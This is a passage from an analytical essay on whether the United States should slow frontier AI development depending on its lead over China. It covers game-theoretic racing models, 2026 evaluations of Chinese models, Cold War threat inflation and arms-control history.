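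Slow detection makes this harder. If a country can cheat for k years before its rival notices, δᵏ must reach the same threshold. In Gan's case, a two-year delay raises the required δ from 0.32 to 0.56, and a four-year delay raises it to 0.75. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. When safety research moves at half speed, a firm that cheats unnoticed for six months gains a three-month lead and keeps it even if its rival then starts racing. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Gan points out that a follower that cheats must first close the gap, so an existing lead also gives the leader more time to react.

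The threat of future racing fails if cheating can end the contest. Suppose that one year of cheating has a probability q of giving the cheater a permanent victory, worth T every year from then on. Its rival can punish it only if that does not happen, so the condition becomes:

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − q)(T − P)]

With Gan's payoffs, a 50 percent chance of permanent victory doubles the required δ to about 0.64. Above about 68 percent, the required δ is more than 1, so no amount of patience is enough. If victory is certain, a country gets T forever by cheating and only R by staying honest.

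*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that two evenly matched players race, however bad the possible catastrophe is, if the first to deploy gains a large enough advantage. A player that expects its rival to deploy anyway will face the catastrophe whether or not it waits, so a worse catastrophe gives it no extra reason to wait. A winner-take-all prize is less damaging to restraint that depends on a lead, since a leader in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe can still be careful if it is far enough ahead.

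Even without such a prize, matching requires some trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm worries that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If both think this likely enough, they race until disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also means each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. The firms can agree to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it arrives somewhat faster, each prefers to wait for the other and neither stops. Once the average delay falls below about 0.6, a firm is willing to stop first. Stopping is permanent in this model, so it overstates the danger of going first for a government that could restart its program.

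A leader might also secure a follower's restraint by sharing discoveries instead of restraining itself. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep the deal without outside enforcement, but when technological leadership is very valuable, the deal works only for some sizes of lead.

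## How large must a lead be to count as secure, and who decides?

In the formal models, the size of a leader's advantage is known. But in 2026, published estimates of the American lead over the best Chinese AI ranged from a couple of weeks to nearly a year. A country that wants to keep a six-month lead has no room to slow down if the lowest estimate is right, and can give up several months if the highest is.

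### A lead in what?

Anthropic's *2028* paper divides the contest into four fronts: building the most capable models, putting AI to work at home, supplying it to the rest of the world, and staying politically stable while AI changes the economy. Anthropic considers the first the most important, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. Bauschard's longer list separates cyberattack from cyberdefense and includes robotics, autonomous weapons, energy and technical education.

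The United States leads on only some of these measures. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as Caixin Global (2026) summarizes it, lists 50 American models to China's 30 and $285.9 billion in American private investment. China leads in robots and accounts for 41 percent of the top research papers. The biggest American advantage is in computing power, at roughly ten times China's.

The right measure depends on what the lead is for. If the United States wants to pause for safety work, it needs to know whether China could build a better model in the meantime, and that depends heavily on computing power. If it fears military defeat, a small difference between two models may not matter. Bauschard would ask whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, whether a military can deploy it at scale, and whether it will outlast the next model release. Anthropic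 thinks a new capability in hacking or drone coordination could be deployed within weeks. In that case, a lead of several months in models protects a country only if its armed forces adopt new models quickly.

Anthropic says America has a "substantial lead" in computing power and a position of great strength, but also that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence. These claims can both be true, since the chips a country has today determine the models it can build later. The large lead in computing power suggests that the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic wants is within reach, and the small lead in model intelligence suggests that the government must act now, but neither shows how many months a government could safely give up.

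Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that China was managing to stay six to eight months behind, but only by relying more and more on American technology. That makes the lead look stable from month to month but easy to lose if the American government stops enforcing its controls.

### What the 2026 tests found

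The US government's own estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to Biden's AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine sets of problems in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) used a method from exam design called item response theory, which gives each model an ability, θ, and each problem a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the problem is

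1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI chose the values that best fit the results, then looked for the date when American models reached V4 Pro's ability. The closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. The difference came from the choice of tests. V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5, the best American model CAISI tested, at 96 percent on problems from a high-school math contest. On a private software test that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given problem were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

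The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method to combine many benchmarks into one index. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which suggests that the gap between the two countries had narrowed, although this second comparison does not measure that gap directly.

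The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models are closing the gap with the frontier in hacking skills. It put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks with many steps.

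Then on July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that K3 was the first Chinese model to beat every American model on a ranking of website coding based on users' preferences. K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems on the FrontierMath test, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

A week later, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. These were small, preliminary tests of one kind of skill. Although K3 was behind, it was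 still dangerous, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) showed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* how much the measured lead depends on the index. K3 was less than two months behind the US frontier on a popular index that gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding tasks. On Epoch AI's broader index, it was four to five months behind, based on a preliminary score.

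| Measured by | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking skills, two Chinese open models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Agents and everyday coding, Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | General ability, Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

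News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026, when it fell to 6 percent, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that it was about 3 percent by October. Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise. When a test has a maximum score, two models can also score close together because the test has become too easy for both.

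### Looking back and looking ahead

Every gap in the table measures how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. But a country deciding whether to pause needs to know how long China would take to reach the current American level. The two figures are the same only if both countries advance at the same steady pace. If China advances more slowly, it will need longer to cover the distance than the United States did.

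The blogger scaling01 also estimated this, projecting from the trend in Chinese models that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and nearly eight months after K3 came out. So on the same index, K3 was about five months behind looking back, and China needed about eight more months to match Mythos Preview.

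Public tests also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by late February, more than a month before the partners did. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back stronger systems when K3 came out. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know less about them.

Rankings change quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 was third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, after several American companies released new models. These changes in rank neither ended the American lead in July nor made it secure by September.

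### The claims made for these numbers

Many people thought China had erased America's AI lead. The day after K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's "commanding lead" was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two or three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two or three months behind afterwards. Epoch AI puts the largest gap since 2023 at 14 months, so Zhang's first figure looks too high and his second too low.

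By November, Ahmed (2026) had warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Seven weeks before that warning, China Daily had announced a record-low gap.

No American law defines a secure lead or names anyone to declare one, and nearly everyone able to estimate the lead has a stake in the answer. Under the government's AI Action Plan, CAISI is supposed to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of the competition, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. NIST also describes CAISI as part of its effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI publishes its methods, which helps, but it works for one of the competitors. The president and the Commerce Department decide what to do with its results, and the companies know the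 most about their own unreleased models.

### Three gaps that were not there

Threat inflation means presenting a rival as stronger or closer than the available evidence supports. Britain had such a naval scare in 1909, but the best-documented cases come from the Cold War, because historians can now compare the estimates with later counts.

The first concerned bombers. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 of the new Soviet long-range bombers. According to the usual account, there were only 18, and ten of them flew past twice. By 1956, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960. It ended up with fewer than 200. The US Air Force, which produced some of the highest estimates, would also get more bombers in response. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who wanted to be president, held hearings,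 and Congress added more than $900 million to the Air Force budget. By 1960 the United States had over 1,500 bombers that could carry nuclear weapons.

From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and found far fewer bombers than expected. Concern then shifted to missiles. In August 1958, after the launch of Sputnik, a National Intelligence Estimate predicted that the Soviet Union could have about 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Satellite photographs led the intelligence agencies to cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961, and the true number was probably lower. The United States had more than that on land and about 80 missiles on submarines. The Air Force had predictably given higher estimates of Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy.

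John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election and won. President Eisenhower had doubted that it existed, but much of his evidence came from secret flights. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap. The government still eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. It had other reasons to build them, including wanting weapons that could survive an attack, but its existing lead did not make it build less.

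In 1976 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), George H. W. Bush, let outside experts review the same secret material as the agency's analysts. The historian Richard Pipes led this group, Team B, most of whose members already thought the CIA was too complacent. Team B suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the 235 or so it actually had. It also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound. Team B argued that this absence was hard to explain and might mean the system was already in use, a way of reasoning that makes it impossible to find evidence that a rival is behind.

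Members of Team B helped popularize the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when Soviet missiles would supposedly be accurate enough to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Ronald Reagan campaigned on it in 1980 and gave several of its proponents jobs in his administration. In 1983 a commission he had appointed pointed out that American submarines and bombers would survive such an attack and could retaliate. American intelligence agencies later concluded that one of the main Soviet missiles was less accurate than they had thought. The United States still built 100 B-1 bombers and deployed 50 large MX missiles, which it put in old Minuteman silos of the kind that were supposed to be vulnerable.

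In two of these cases, the rival encouraged the overestimate. The Soviet air force staged the flypast, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Soviet leaders wanted to look strong, American services wanted larger budgets, and opposition politicians wanted an issue to campaign on, so none of them had much reason to publicize a lower number.

Overestimating a rival is especially harmful to the lead condition, because every lead then looks insecure and the time to slow down never arrives. A leader following that condition in 1960 would have felt obliged to race while far ahead.

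### Is there a missile gap in AI?

Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times in October 2021 that the United States would have no chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that the contest was "already over". He blamed slow government, companies that would not work with the military, and long debates about AI ethics, so he treated caution as one of the causes of defeat. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, so the contest was clearly not over in 2021. This record does not settle a forecast about the late 2030s, and Chaillan was concerned with military use as well as models.

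In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. R1 scores 139 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, announced a month before R1 and released in April, scores 147. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that four months after R1, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said DeepSeek had been over-hyped and was not a threat, though it might be a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, so it had reasons both to take China seriously and to say that the controls were working.

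The comparison with Sputnik is better than Andreessen may have intended. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had powerful rockets, but people wrongly inferred that it had hundreds of missiles ready for use. R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could build a good reasoning model cheaply, but not that China could build as many frontier models as American companies.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". Within hours Nvidia issued a softer statement in which he called China "nanoseconds behind" and said America had to win by attracting developers worldwide. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored slightly below o3 on Epoch AI's index, nearly seven months after o3's release. Huang was partly talking about the future, and China's cheap electricity is a real advantage. His company also wanted permission to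 sell more chips to China. Cold War alarms were usually arguments for building more and selling the rival less, but Huang used a similar alarm to argue for selling the rival more.

Chinese officials and companies have mixed incentives too. A small gap helps national pride and sales of models abroad, and Anthropic suspects state media of calling export controls futile in order to influence Washington. Executives at Chinese laboratories have more often complained that a shortage of chips will leave them further behind. Even China Daily quoted Chinese experts on their country's weaknesses in difficult reasoning, original research and chip software.

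It is also unclear whether China is racing to build general AI at all. In August 2025 its government set targets for AI devices and agents to reach 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Anthropic acknowledges that Beijing prioritizes spreading AI through the economy and building it into robots. The Cairo Review goes further and describes all the leading Chinese developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. Anthropic disputes this, pointing to military purchases of Chinese models and the tens of billions of dollars the state has put into AI and chips.

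Some Chinese companies say they want to build general AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, called it the company's goal in 2024, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of building superintelligence in 2025. The evidence is consistent with several Chinese companies trying to reach the frontier and a government that cares at least as much about using AI widely. If that is right, China might not launch the crash program that Aschenbrenner feared, but its companies would probably keep catching up during an American pause.

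Exaggerated claims about open AI models don't last as long as those about bombers and missiles, because anyone with enough hardware can test an open model. Belief in the missile gap lasted about three years, while government testers had preliminary results for K3 within a week. They can't test secret models, computing clusters abroad or military systems this way, so a new missile gap would be most likely to develop there.

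### When the alarm was right

The United States has underestimated its rivals as well. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. A CIA report dated three weeks later, before the agency had learned of the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. Spies inside the American program had helped the Soviet scientists. A leader that estimates only what its rival can do alone will miss such help. Smuggled chips and distillation raise the same difficulty now. McGuire reports White House claims that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American laboratories.

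The Soviet launches of 1957 surprised the American public more than the government. In August the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile before the United States had completed a full-range flight, and in October it launched Sputnik. American intelligence had judged a satellite launch that year possible, but officials had not prepared the public for how it would feel to be second.

After overestimating Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, US analysts began to underestimate them. In 1974, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared Pentagon forecasts from the 1960s with later counts and found that most had been too low, because the Soviet Union kept building missiles after analysts expected it to stop. Team B was right that official estimates could understate Soviet strength, even though many of its own estimates were wrong.

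K3 is a smaller example. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027. Later tests suggest that K3 was not Fable's equal overall, but it was closer than most people had expected. Fortune also noted that the surprise could support either looser controls, to help American companies stay ahead, or tougher ones against China.

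A leader that overestimates its rival races when it could have slowed down, and may needlessly build a dangerous system. A leader that underestimates its rival may slow down when it has no lead, and so risk losing. Careful measurement can make both errors smaller, but which one is worse depends on whether the main danger is losing or the technology itself.

### What a threshold would need

If officials decide what "secure" means only after seeing the latest estimate, whoever wants to keep racing can always ask for a few more months. A threshold fixed in advance would make this harder. It would have to specify the capabilities that matter and the tests for them, including private tests that developers can't train for. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro already works this way for general ability, but nobody has published an equivalent for military use.

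The threshold would also have to account for future changes in the lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a government planning to slow down should ask what the gap would be if it did. They separate what Chinese laboratories can do with their own chips, talent and data from what those laboratories gain through smuggling, distillation, spying and other American sources. Predicting how fast China would advance during a pause would require estimating each part, using evidence that companies and intelligence agencies now keep private, including the abilities of unreleased American models.

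Someone would have to choose the numbers. The forecast by scaling01 implies that in July 2026 China needed 7.7 months to match the best known American model, with a 90 percent range of about 5.4 to 11 months. Suppose the United States wants to preserve a six-month lead and China continues at its normal pace. The United States could then give up 1.7 months of its lead on the central estimate, nothing at the low end, and about five months at the high end. A rule to slow down only when more than six months ahead would therefore also have to specify how certain the government must be of its lead, and what it should do until it is that certain.

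Whoever estimates the lead should gain nothing from the answer, which rules out the companies and probably the armed services. A panel that reports to Congress and publishes its range, its methods and any dissent would be harder to pressure than an agency whose job includes promoting American leadership. Its estimates would need to expire after a few months, because a ranking can change completely in that time. The rule would also need a default, either racing or slowing down, in case the panel could not agree on a new estimate by then. Either default would give everyone who prefers it a reason to dispute the estimate.

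## Did negotiating from strength produce arms control in the Cold War?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to gain a decisive advantage in AI and then offer China a deal. American officials adopted the same approach to the Soviet Union in 1950, and its supporters credit it with the arms control agreements of 1972 and 1987. They often merge three claims: that American strength brought the Soviet Union to the table, that it got the United States better terms, and that it made the United States willing to hold back. The case for restraint tied to a technological lead depends on the third claim, which has the least support in the Cold War record.

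### Build up first, negotiate later

Secretary of State Dean Acheson set out the approach of negotiating from strength in early 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China. He thought an agreement with Moscow was useful only if it recorded existing facts. *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR* (Love, 1950), a State Department memo on his speeches, gives his example of Berlin, where the Soviets had violated agreements on Western rights until the airlift left them with nothing to gain from doing so.

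Acheson believed that weak countries tempted Moscow to expand and that no agreement about them would last, so he wanted to strengthen them first with economic aid and arms. In a June 1950 statement, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces, he called for "situations of strength" as the only basis for lasting agreement with the Soviet government.

He expected working agreements once the West had eliminated all its areas of weakness, a standard that no alliance is likely to meet. He also did not expect an agreement to end the build-up. He said in a conversation recorded by the State Department that the United States must maintain its strength even after settling the seven issues he had raised in a speech at Berkeley, which included arms control.

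The fullest case for building up before bargaining is in *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper that a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote in the spring of 1950. Nitze's group argued that the terms of any agreement would reflect the balance of power, which was moving against the United States. They expected that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack.

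The United States was still well ahead in atomic weapons, but Nitze's group wrote that the country was not prepared to threaten to use them to extract an agreement. The United States was also behind in conventional forces, so a ban on atomic weapons, such as the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 had proposed, would disarm it more than the Soviet Union. If the Soviets then invaded Western Europe, the United States would have to fight while rebuilding the weapons it had given up. Once the West had enough conventional forces to stop an invasion, it could seek agreements in any order.

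Nitze's group thought that until then, an offer to negotiate a general settlement "could be only a tactic" for winning public support and reducing the immediate risk of war. They did not specify how much strength would be enough for serious talks. They even doubted that the United States should accept effective control of both atomic and conventional weapons if Moscow offered it without changing its other policies. They thought such an offer unlikely, but their caution shows how little the build-up committed the United States to restraint.

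President Truman approved the policy in September 1950, after the Korean War had begun, and American military spending roughly tripled.

### The right moment kept receding

In *Negotiation from Strength* (1962), the Australian scholar Coral Bell argued that Western leaders kept putting off negotiation until they were stronger, and so missed the chance to negotiate when they were strongest. In *Power and International Relations*, a collection of essays on Bell's work, James Richardson explains that these leaders pursued absolute military strength and lost sight of how strong they already were relative to the Soviet Union.

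In the early and mid-1950s, the United States could do far more damage to the Soviet Union than it would suffer in return. After Stalin died in March 1953, Winston Churchill pressed for a summit with the new Soviet leaders. But NATO had agreed in 1952 to raise about 96 divisions within two years and never came close, so by its own standard the West was still weak. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles distrusted negotiation, and public agitation at home made it harder. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, many Americans believed in a missile gap that did not exist, and Nikita Khrushchev was demanding changes in Berlin. The Kirkus review of Bell's *Negotiation from Strength* quotes her judgment that the Western negotiating position in 1960 was "much inferior" to the one in 1950.

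Bell worked without access to official documents and could not show that the Soviet Union would have accepted a reasonable arms agreement in 1953 or 1954. Some agreement was possible, since Moscow withdrew its troops from Austria under a 1955 treaty. Supporters of the build-up can point out that the treaty was signed in the same month West Germany joined NATO. But even if the build-up helped produce that treaty, Bell's complaint about arms control remains, because the West had no rule for deciding when it was strong enough.

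Bell also observed that governments will risk more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. This may help explain why the right moment never came. A government that feels strong has little reason to take the political risks of a deal, while one that feels weak fears the terms it would get. A policy of slowing down only when ahead has the same weakness if it doesn't specify how large the lead must be.

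### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

In the 1960s both superpowers began building anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which use interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. If each side defended its whole country, the other would need more missiles to get through, which would create a demand for still more defenses. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, gave this reason for limiting ABM systems when he explained the 1972 treaty to Congress.

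The best evidence that an American program led Moscow to negotiate comes from before Nixon took office. President Johnson proposed talks in 1967, but the Soviets showed little interest in limiting defenses. In June 1968 the Senate voted to fund an American ABM system called Sentinel, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to talk. The timing suggests that the vote mattered, but Moscow had other reasons to negotiate. It was catching up in long-range missiles, so a freeze would no longer leave it far behind.

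Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in 1969. He planned 12 sites to protect against accidental launches, a small Chinese attack, and Soviet attacks on some American missile fields. In August Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie in the Senate to save the program.

The documents in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) show that the White House did not initially seek restraint. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest" because it would make the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike. He and Nixon wanted to build a limited defense and use the program to get Soviet concessions on offensive missiles.

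The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. In April 1970 the United States offered to limit each country's missile defenses to its capital. The White House may have expected a refusal, which would have helped it ask Congress for more missile defense sites, but the Soviets were interested. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that news of their interest would leak and weaken support for Safeguard, the American missile defense program. Over the next year, American negotiators sought more sites than they had first proposed.

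| Date | Proposal or agreement | American sites | Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | American offer, capitals only | 1 | 1 |
| March 1971 | American offer | 4 | 1 |
| July 1971 | American offer | 3 | 1 |
| August 1971 | American offer | 2 | 1 |
| September 1971 | Soviet position | 2 | 2 |
| May 1972 | ABM Treaty | 2 | 2 |
| 1974 | Protocol to the treaty | 1 | 1 |

The Soviets thought the four-to-one offer was absurd. Nixon knew that his own negotiators considered it hopeless, but he hoped it would make Moscow fear a nationwide American system. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides reported an estimate that four missile-defense sites would save only about 10 more Minuteman missiles from a severe Soviet attack than no defense. That August Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the sites, but he wanted to keep asking for them because the administration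 had requested the money and they put pressure on the Soviets.

The treaty that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on May 26, 1972, allowed each country one missile-defense site near its capital and one at a missile field, the arrangement the Soviets had favored in September. Each site could have up to 100 interceptors. Two years later the countries agreed to keep only one site each, as in the first American offer, although the United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota instead of Washington. Congress voted to close that site soon after it became operational in 1975.

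### What did Safeguard buy?

Safeguard probably helped the United States more in the talks on offensive missiles. Moscow came to prefer an agreement on ABMs alone, but Nixon and Kissinger insisted on linking defensive and offensive limits, as the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* recounts. In May 1971 the Soviets agreed to negotiate both together. The resulting SALT I agreements consisted of the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on offensive missiles. The freeze stopped the Soviets from adding land-based intercontinental missiles and capped their modern missile submarines at 62.

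The gain was modest even by the administration's own estimates. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office projected that without a freeze the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years, with more than 1,000 missiles, compared with the 950 missiles the agreement allowed. Kissinger's staff also conceded that Moscow might not have intended to build more land-based missiles. The available copy of these notes comes from a hobbyist's website, but the documents Burr collected support the notes' account of Safeguard's trouble in Congress.

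The Soviets also had their own reasons to limit missile defense. In August 1970, CIA analysts reported that they had significantly scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they had recognized that a determined attack could overwhelm the system. Safeguard may have made the Soviets more eager for a deal, but they doubted that the defense they were giving up would work.

The notes contain stronger evidence about American restraint. According to them, Congress would not fund the full Safeguard system "under any circumstances", and the four-site version drew support mainly as a bargaining chip. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next missile submarine could not be ready before 1978, so the limits it accepted on offensive weapons covered only what it was not about to build. The agreements did not limit multiple warheads, and the United States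 continued to put them on its missiles. Kissinger's office summed up the arrangement as stopping "at least part of their programs while we continue our own programs", and wanted Congress to strongly support a new submarine, a new bomber and a missile defense for Washington.

The ABM Treaty still required real restraint, since the United States gave up the option of a nationwide missile defense. The National Security Archive credits the treaty, which lasted until 2002, with preventing a race in missile defenses and perhaps slightly slowing the race in offensive weapons. But each country accepted the limit because the other did, so the treaty is an example of restraint tied to a rival's matching. Domestic opposition also made the American concession easier. *The bargaining chip theory*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, pointed out that the one chip the United States had cashed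 in was a program that Congress and the public strongly opposed paying for.

### NATO's two tracks

SALT I left out the Soviet missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In 1976 the Soviet Union began replacing its older ones with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometers. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, worried that if the superpowers were equal in long-range weapons, the Soviet advantage within Europe would matter more.

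On December 12, 1979, NATO adopted its dual-track decision. The alliance would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in five European countries, starting in 1983, while the United States offered to negotiate limits on such weapons. The four-year wait gave Moscow time to make a deal before any missiles arrived.

Talks began in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its land-based intermediate-range missiles. Some of his officials expected Moscow to refuse, and it did, because it would have given up hundreds of missiles in exchange for ones NATO had not yet deployed.

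In July 1982 Nitze, now the chief American negotiator, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods. Each country would have 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would not deploy the Pershing II. Neither government accepted it. That December the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s in Europe to 162, the number of comparable British and French missiles, if NATO deployed none of its new missiles. The threat of deployment had therefore produced some Soviet concessions, but no offer close to zero missiles.

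The first missiles arrived in November 1983, despite huge protests in Western Europe. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on November 23, the day after the West German parliament approved the deployment. Within a month, the talks on long-range weapons had stopped too. At this stage, the build-up had driven the Soviet Union to stop negotiating.

In January 1985 the Soviets agreed to return to arms talks. Their walkout had failed to stop NATO's missile deployments, which were still under way, and they wanted to negotiate about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research program on missile defense, including space-based defense, that Reagan had announced in March 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise cannot explain the decision, because Konstantin Chernenko was still in power. Together, NATO's missiles and SDI are fairly good evidence that American strength brought the Soviets back.

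Gorbachev took over in March 1985, as the talks resumed. In October 1986 he and Reagan met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing on enormous cuts, but Gorbachev made them conditional on limits to SDI, which Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to treat missiles in Europe separately from SDI. By July he had also accepted a worldwide ban that covered shorter-range missiles.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and let each country inspect the other's missile sites. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

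### Why did Moscow accept zero?

The American missiles clearly improved the terms. In 1981 the United States had not yet deployed any that it could trade away, and Brezhnev rejected the zero option. In 1987 it had hundreds in Europe, and Gorbachev accepted an even broader version of the same proposal. He later compared the Pershing IIs to a pistol at his country's head, because they could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. It is hard to see why he would have destroyed more than 1,800 missiles if NATO had never deployed any.

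But the missiles alone do not explain the change, because Andropov and Chernenko faced the same deployment and refused to give up all their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet economy had been stagnating for years. Military spending took perhaps 15 percent or more of its output, and in 1986 the price of oil, its most important export, fell by more than half. These economic problems gave Gorbachev a strong reason to want calmer relations with the West. They explain the treaty itself less well, since intermediate-range missiles were a small part of the military budget and the Soviet Union had already paid for them. Gorbachev did not announce large cuts in troops and military spending until December 1988 and January 1989.

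Gorbachev's ideas about security help explain the timing and generosity of his concessions. He came to believe that the Soviet Union could not make itself safe by making the West feel less safe, and he regarded the original SS-20 deployment as a reckless mistake. He stopped demanding compensation for British and French missiles, accepted intrusive inspections and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He even gave up the SS-23, which his generals said had too short a range for the treaty to cover. A leader yielding only to pressure would probably have bargained harder.

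Some people give SDI much of the credit. Bell later argued that it was the most effective of Reagan's signals. Soviet doctrine treated defense as part of a plan for attack, so Soviet analysts saw SDI as part of a coherent offensive plan. In Bell's view, Reagan's harsh words left Moscow unable to compete, while his milder conduct kept the contest from escalating. Michael Wesley, another contributor to *Power and International Relations*, finds this unconvincing because he doubts that experienced Soviet leaders would have panicked at Reagan's words while his actions reassured them.

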